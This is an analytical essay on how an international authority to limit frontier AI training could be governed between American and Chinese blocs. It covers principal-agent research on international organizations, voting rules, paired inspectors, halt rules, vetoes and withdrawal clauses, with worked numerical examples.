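*Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* (Jankauskas 2021) measures control and staff behavior separately in eight organizations. The control score, out of 6, covers factors such as who evaluates the staff, how often the board meets, who appoints senior officials and how easily members can agree on sanctions. The behavior score, also out of 6, draws on 131 interviews with staff and measures how actively they push their own proposals, mobilize outside support and use their formal powers to defend their own interests.

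States controlled the IMF most tightly, at 4.9, but its staff scored 5.5 for self-interested behavior. They controlled NATO most loosely, at 2.1, and its staff scored only 1.5. The ILO and the UN refugee agency better fit the usual theory that tighter control reduces self-interested behavior. Control was fairly tight at the ILO (2.8), where staff scored 1, and looser at the refugee agency (2.4), where they scored 6. Across all eight organizations, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.3, and without the IMF it is about zero.

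Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024) conclude in *More control–less agency slack?* that member states must consider what an organization's staff are like to find the right level of control. This seems right, but the study measures initiative more than disobedience. Staff who push their own ideas may be doing what most members want. Members may also have tightened control because the staff were already ambitious, which would hide any benefit of the controls. The choice of measure also makes a big difference. The ILO's staff scored lowest of the eight organizations for self-interested behavior, while Heldt and colleagues count the ILO as a case of slack.

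*More Control*, a conference version of the same work by Jankauskas, Bayerlein and Knill, points to mutual trust and to how staff perceive outside challenges as reasons why some staff behave well with so little supervision. NATO's members are allies who face common threats, but the founders of an AI authority could not count on mutual trust or a common threat, because each bloc would see the other as the main threat.

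### Rivals inside the secretariat

Most principal-agent research is about how member states can control an international organization's staff. *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners* (Kleine, 2018) argues that members also have to control one another inside the secretariat. A government that cannot see how much influence a rival has over officials will assume the worst and build up its own influence, and the rival will do the same.

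During the Cold War, several governments built up such influence in the UN secretariat. Kleine cites a US Senate committee's 1985 conclusion that the Soviet Union would keep its advantage there until the West made a comparable effort. Kleine considers the problem worst in the European Commission, where competition for influence threatened to paralyze the organization. Critics suspected Jacques Delors, its president from 1985 to 1995, of using the post to help France, and other commissioners responded by strengthening their own offices. The average commissioner had 14 personal staff in the 1970s and 25 by 1989, and national governments paid some of them.

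Some coalition governments solve a similar problem by placing a junior minister from one party under a minister from another. Similarly, the senior civil servant in a European Commission department normally has a different nationality from the commissioner in charge, and a reform in the 1990s required each commissioner's office to include at least three nationalities. These arrangements let other governments see how much commissioners favored their home countries, though they did not stop the favoritism.

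The United States and China would probably find it easier to have the authority's officials monitor one another than to agree on which officials are neutral. Each would assume that some officials sympathize with the other side, and would want colleagues working closely enough with them to notice when they act on that sympathy.

### The tools and their side effects

| Tool | What it prevents | New failure it invites |
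|---|---|---|
| Double majority (a majority within each bloc) | One bloc outvoting the other | Deadlock |
| Weighted votes | Weaker states outvoting the strongest | Capture by the strongest state, and exit by its rival |
| Paired inspectors | One bloc hiding or inventing a violation | Leaks, and deadlock if both must sign |
| Limits on staff lent by governments and companies | Capture by one of them | A shortage of experts |
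| Split budgets | One payer buying influence | Either payer can stop the work |
| Fixed terms for the head | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | An empty post when the term ends |
| Expiry date | A permanent loss of control | Exit by refusing to renew |
| National monitoring | Dependence on the authority's word | Leaks, and two versions of the facts |

Suppose one bloc has 15 members and the other has 35. Under simple majority rule, the larger bloc can win every vote. Under a double majority, which requires a majority in each bloc, any eight members of the smaller bloc can stop a decision. The council of the International Seabed Authority has a similar rule. Most of its important decisions need two-thirds of the votes and fail if a majority in any one of its groups of states opposes them. If the members of each bloc follow their leader, a double majority in effect gives the United States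 and China a veto each.

Governments could instead weight votes by computing power or by payments to the budget. Either set of weights could soon be out of date, and the IMF's experience suggests that a state with a large share would resist any change. Weighting votes by computing power would also reward states for adding more of it, which the authority is supposed to limit.

Paired inspectors are the closest equivalent to the Commission's mixed offices. For short-notice visits, Scher and colleagues would require both the inspected country and the country requesting the visit to approve the inspectors. They would also place American and Chinese auditors in organizations whose work is hard to tell apart from banned research.

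Requiring both inspectors to sign the report prevents most false alarms but lets more violations go unreported. Suppose each inspector would notice a real violation 80 percent of the time and wrongly report one 5 percent of the time, independently of the other. If both must sign, they report 64 percent of violations and almost never raise a false alarm. If either may report alone, they report 96 percent of violations, but false alarms rise to nearly 10 percent. Requiring both signatures also lets the host bloc's inspector suppress any finding. Separate reports avoid this, and other governments can decide how much to believe an accusation that only the rival's inspector makes.

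The evidence on loans of staff (secondment) is mixed. Officials on loan from a government usually expect to return to it, so they can turn the secretariat into the kind of contest Kleine describes. But the study of UN institutions links slack to staff whom member states do not control. The authority might compromise by employing inspectors itself for fixed terms, with a cap on the share from any one country or company. Loyalty would still be a problem, because an AI expert near the end of a contract may be thinking about a job at a company under inspection. A ban on taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it would also put off some of the best candidates.

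If each bloc funded its own division, the authority would resemble the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, with two budgets and many opportunities to shift blame. A joint fund that both blocs pay into years in advance would avoid this. But it would also weaken each bloc's threat to stop paying, so governments that rely on that threat may reject such a fund.

A fixed term protects the head of the authority only while it lasts. When it ends, either bloc could leave the post empty by refusing to agree on a successor, as happened with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. The treaty could say that if the blocs have not agreed by a certain date, they must choose by lot from a list of candidates whom both approved earlier. A bloc that expected to gain from an empty post would then gain nothing by delaying.

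An expiry date makes a treaty easier to sign, but it also rewards waiting. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a limit on the computing power used in training end after five years. In the meantime, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Companies that expected no renewal could spend the last year preparing a much larger training run, and anyone who wanted to influence governments would know when to lobby. In 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, only two days before it was due to end. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

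National monitoring has a long history in arms control. The START treaties left each side to check the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, included a promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring. Scher and colleagues borrow that promise for their draft, which also forbids governments to hide activities from such monitoring. A government that watches data centers itself can tell if inspectors are missing something, which gives it some control over them without a vote. But it may be unable to prove an accusation without revealing how it knows. If the United States and China each end up believing only their own intelligence services, the authority's findings will mostly matter to countries that have no such services.

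### A 30-day halt

Suppose the staff see signs of danger in a training run in one bloc (the host) and order a 30-day halt. Under a confirmation rule, the order lapses after a few days unless both blocs confirm it. Under a cancellation rule, it stands for the full 30 days unless both blocs cancel it.

Suppose the halt sets the host back 6 units in lost time and gives its rival 2, because the rival can catch up a little. If the danger is real, the halt also spares each bloc a loss of 20. When the probability of real danger is p, the host's expected gain from the halt is 20p − 6 and the rival's is 20p + 2.

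| Chance that the danger is real | Host's expected gain | Rival's expected gain | Confirmation rule | Cancellation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | 3 | Order lapses | Order stands |
| 20% | −2 | 6 | Order lapses | Order stands |
| 40% | 2 | 10 | Order stands | Order stands |

The host will confirm a halt only if the danger is at least 30 percent likely. The rival will never agree to cancel one, because it gains even from a false alarm. Under the confirmation rule, the host therefore decides whether a halt continues past the first few days. The cancellation rule leaves the decision with the staff, because a halt stands as long as one bloc is content with it.

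For the two blocs together, a halt is worthwhile if the danger is at least 10 percent likely. The confirmation rule blocks useful halts when the danger is between 10 and 30 percent likely, and the cancellation rule allows wasteful ones when it is less than 10 percent likely. The cancellation rule also gives each bloc a reason to send the staff misleading tips about the other.

Suppose the staff will order ten halts, each with a 20 percent chance that the danger is real. The leading bloc will host eight of them because it has more large training runs. Under the cancellation rule, the leading bloc loses 4 in total and the other gains 44. Under the confirmation rule, all ten orders lapse and, if we ignore the first few days, neither bloc gains or loses. The leading bloc would therefore accept only the confirmation rule, and the other would much prefer the cancellation rule.

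If each bloc hosted five of the runs, each would gain 20 under the cancellation rule, so both would agree to it. But if the alarms had only a 5 percent chance of being right, each would lose 10, and both would want the confirmation rule. A record of accurate alarms could therefore persuade rivals to give the staff more power later, as long as neither bloc hosted most of the runs.

At present the United States would probably insist on confirmation. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Seven halts in a row would use up that lead if they stopped the leading American work while China's continued.

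The authority could reduce the conflict by halting a comparable run in the other bloc at the same time. Each bloc would then lose 6 from its own halt and gain 2 from the other's, so both would want the halts whenever the danger was at least 20 percent likely. They would confirm or cancel the same orders, so the choice of rule would hardly matter. But one of the two halts may be unnecessary. The bloc that is behind may also have no run worth stopping, or may start an unimportant one to have something to offer.

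### Too many vetoes

Together, these controls can keep the authority from acting, even if each looks reasonable by itself. Suppose both blocs must approve the inspectors, agree to the visit, accept the report and confirm the order before the staff can halt a run. The halt then depends on eight decisions. If each bloc agrees 90 percent of the time at every step, and the decisions are independent, only 43 percent of proposed halts would go ahead. A bloc with something to hide would agree less often, so the authority would be least able to halt the runs that matter most.

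Negotiators could easily produce such a treaty without intending to. The American delegation would ask for protection wherever China might abuse the authority, the Chinese delegation would do the same, and each would find the other's requests easier to grant than to refuse. Each government could then truthfully tell its legislature that the authority could do nothing important without the government's consent.

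The two blocs would do better to keep a veto only over the decisions that could harm them most. They could let the authority's staff visit declared data centers and report without anyone's approval, and require confirmation only for halts longer than a few days. Either bloc could still end a halt on its own territory, but its rival would know what the inspectors had found and could respond. The blocs would give up some secrecy, but the authority would at least be able to gather information.

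Smaller states would have much less control under any of these arrangements. Kleine expects that mainly large and wealthy states could afford to shadow each other's officials. In the Commission, smaller members relied more on meetings between senior officials, where they could spot decisions that might hurt them. Scher and colleagues would let other countries join the council's discussions only if the United States and China selected them. Governments without a vote might reasonably conclude that the two leading powers had agreed to protect their lead and asked everyone else to help enforce the agreement.

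If enough of these states stay out, the agreement becomes harder to keep. Finke includes a right to withdraw largely because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up. If the two leading powers alienate smaller states, they could create such a competitor and later have a reason to leave. The two powers could let smaller members request inspections, read the reports and vote on general rules without giving them any power over halts in the United States or China. This might not satisfy a country with its own AI ambitions, but it would offer the others more than a promise of safety.

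### The power to leave

A state that leads in AI can leave the authority and continue alone. Suppose that the leader would lose 10 units by leaving, because its rival would also return to unrestricted work, and that the rival would lose 40 if the agreement ended, because it would face a stronger competitor with no limits. Staff who want to keep both states as members can impose rules that set the leader back by up to 10 units and the rival by up to 40. They therefore have a reason to treat the leader more gently, even if the two have equal votes and the leader never threatens to leave.

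The leader's threat to leave probably disciplines the staff more than any vote would. A state needs allies or a veto to win a vote, and the result usually affects only one decision, whereas the staff would have to consider the leader's possible exit in everything they did. But the threat wouldn't work for correcting a single report or removing a single inspector, because nobody would believe that a state would abandon the whole agreement over something so small. *Regaining control of errant agents?* includes the credibility of sanctions among the conditions for control, and a threat to leave presumably has to be credible too.

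The leader's advantage also has limits. If the leader joined mainly to restrain its rival, the rival could end the agreement just as effectively by leaving. The leader's threat to leave would weaken if its lead shrank, or if its government came to fear advanced AI more than losing the race.

Treaties can make leaving easier or harder. Many arms-control treaties let a state withdraw if it says that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the NPT the next year, though many governments do not recognize its withdrawal. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, about the time it took to build the fastest-built frontier data center. About 70 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study require longer notice.

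Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A country would have to give a year's notice and would lose its larger AI clusters. These terms would protect the authority from threats by the leading state, if the other members could enforce them. But the leading state would have less reason to join, because it would know before signing how hard it would be to leave. Finke's shorter notice period is more likely to attract the leading state, but would make its threat to leave easier to carry out.

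Even four months' notice of withdrawal would be useful if inspectors kept their access until the last day. The other states would then know whether the departing government had already started the training run it was leaving to do.
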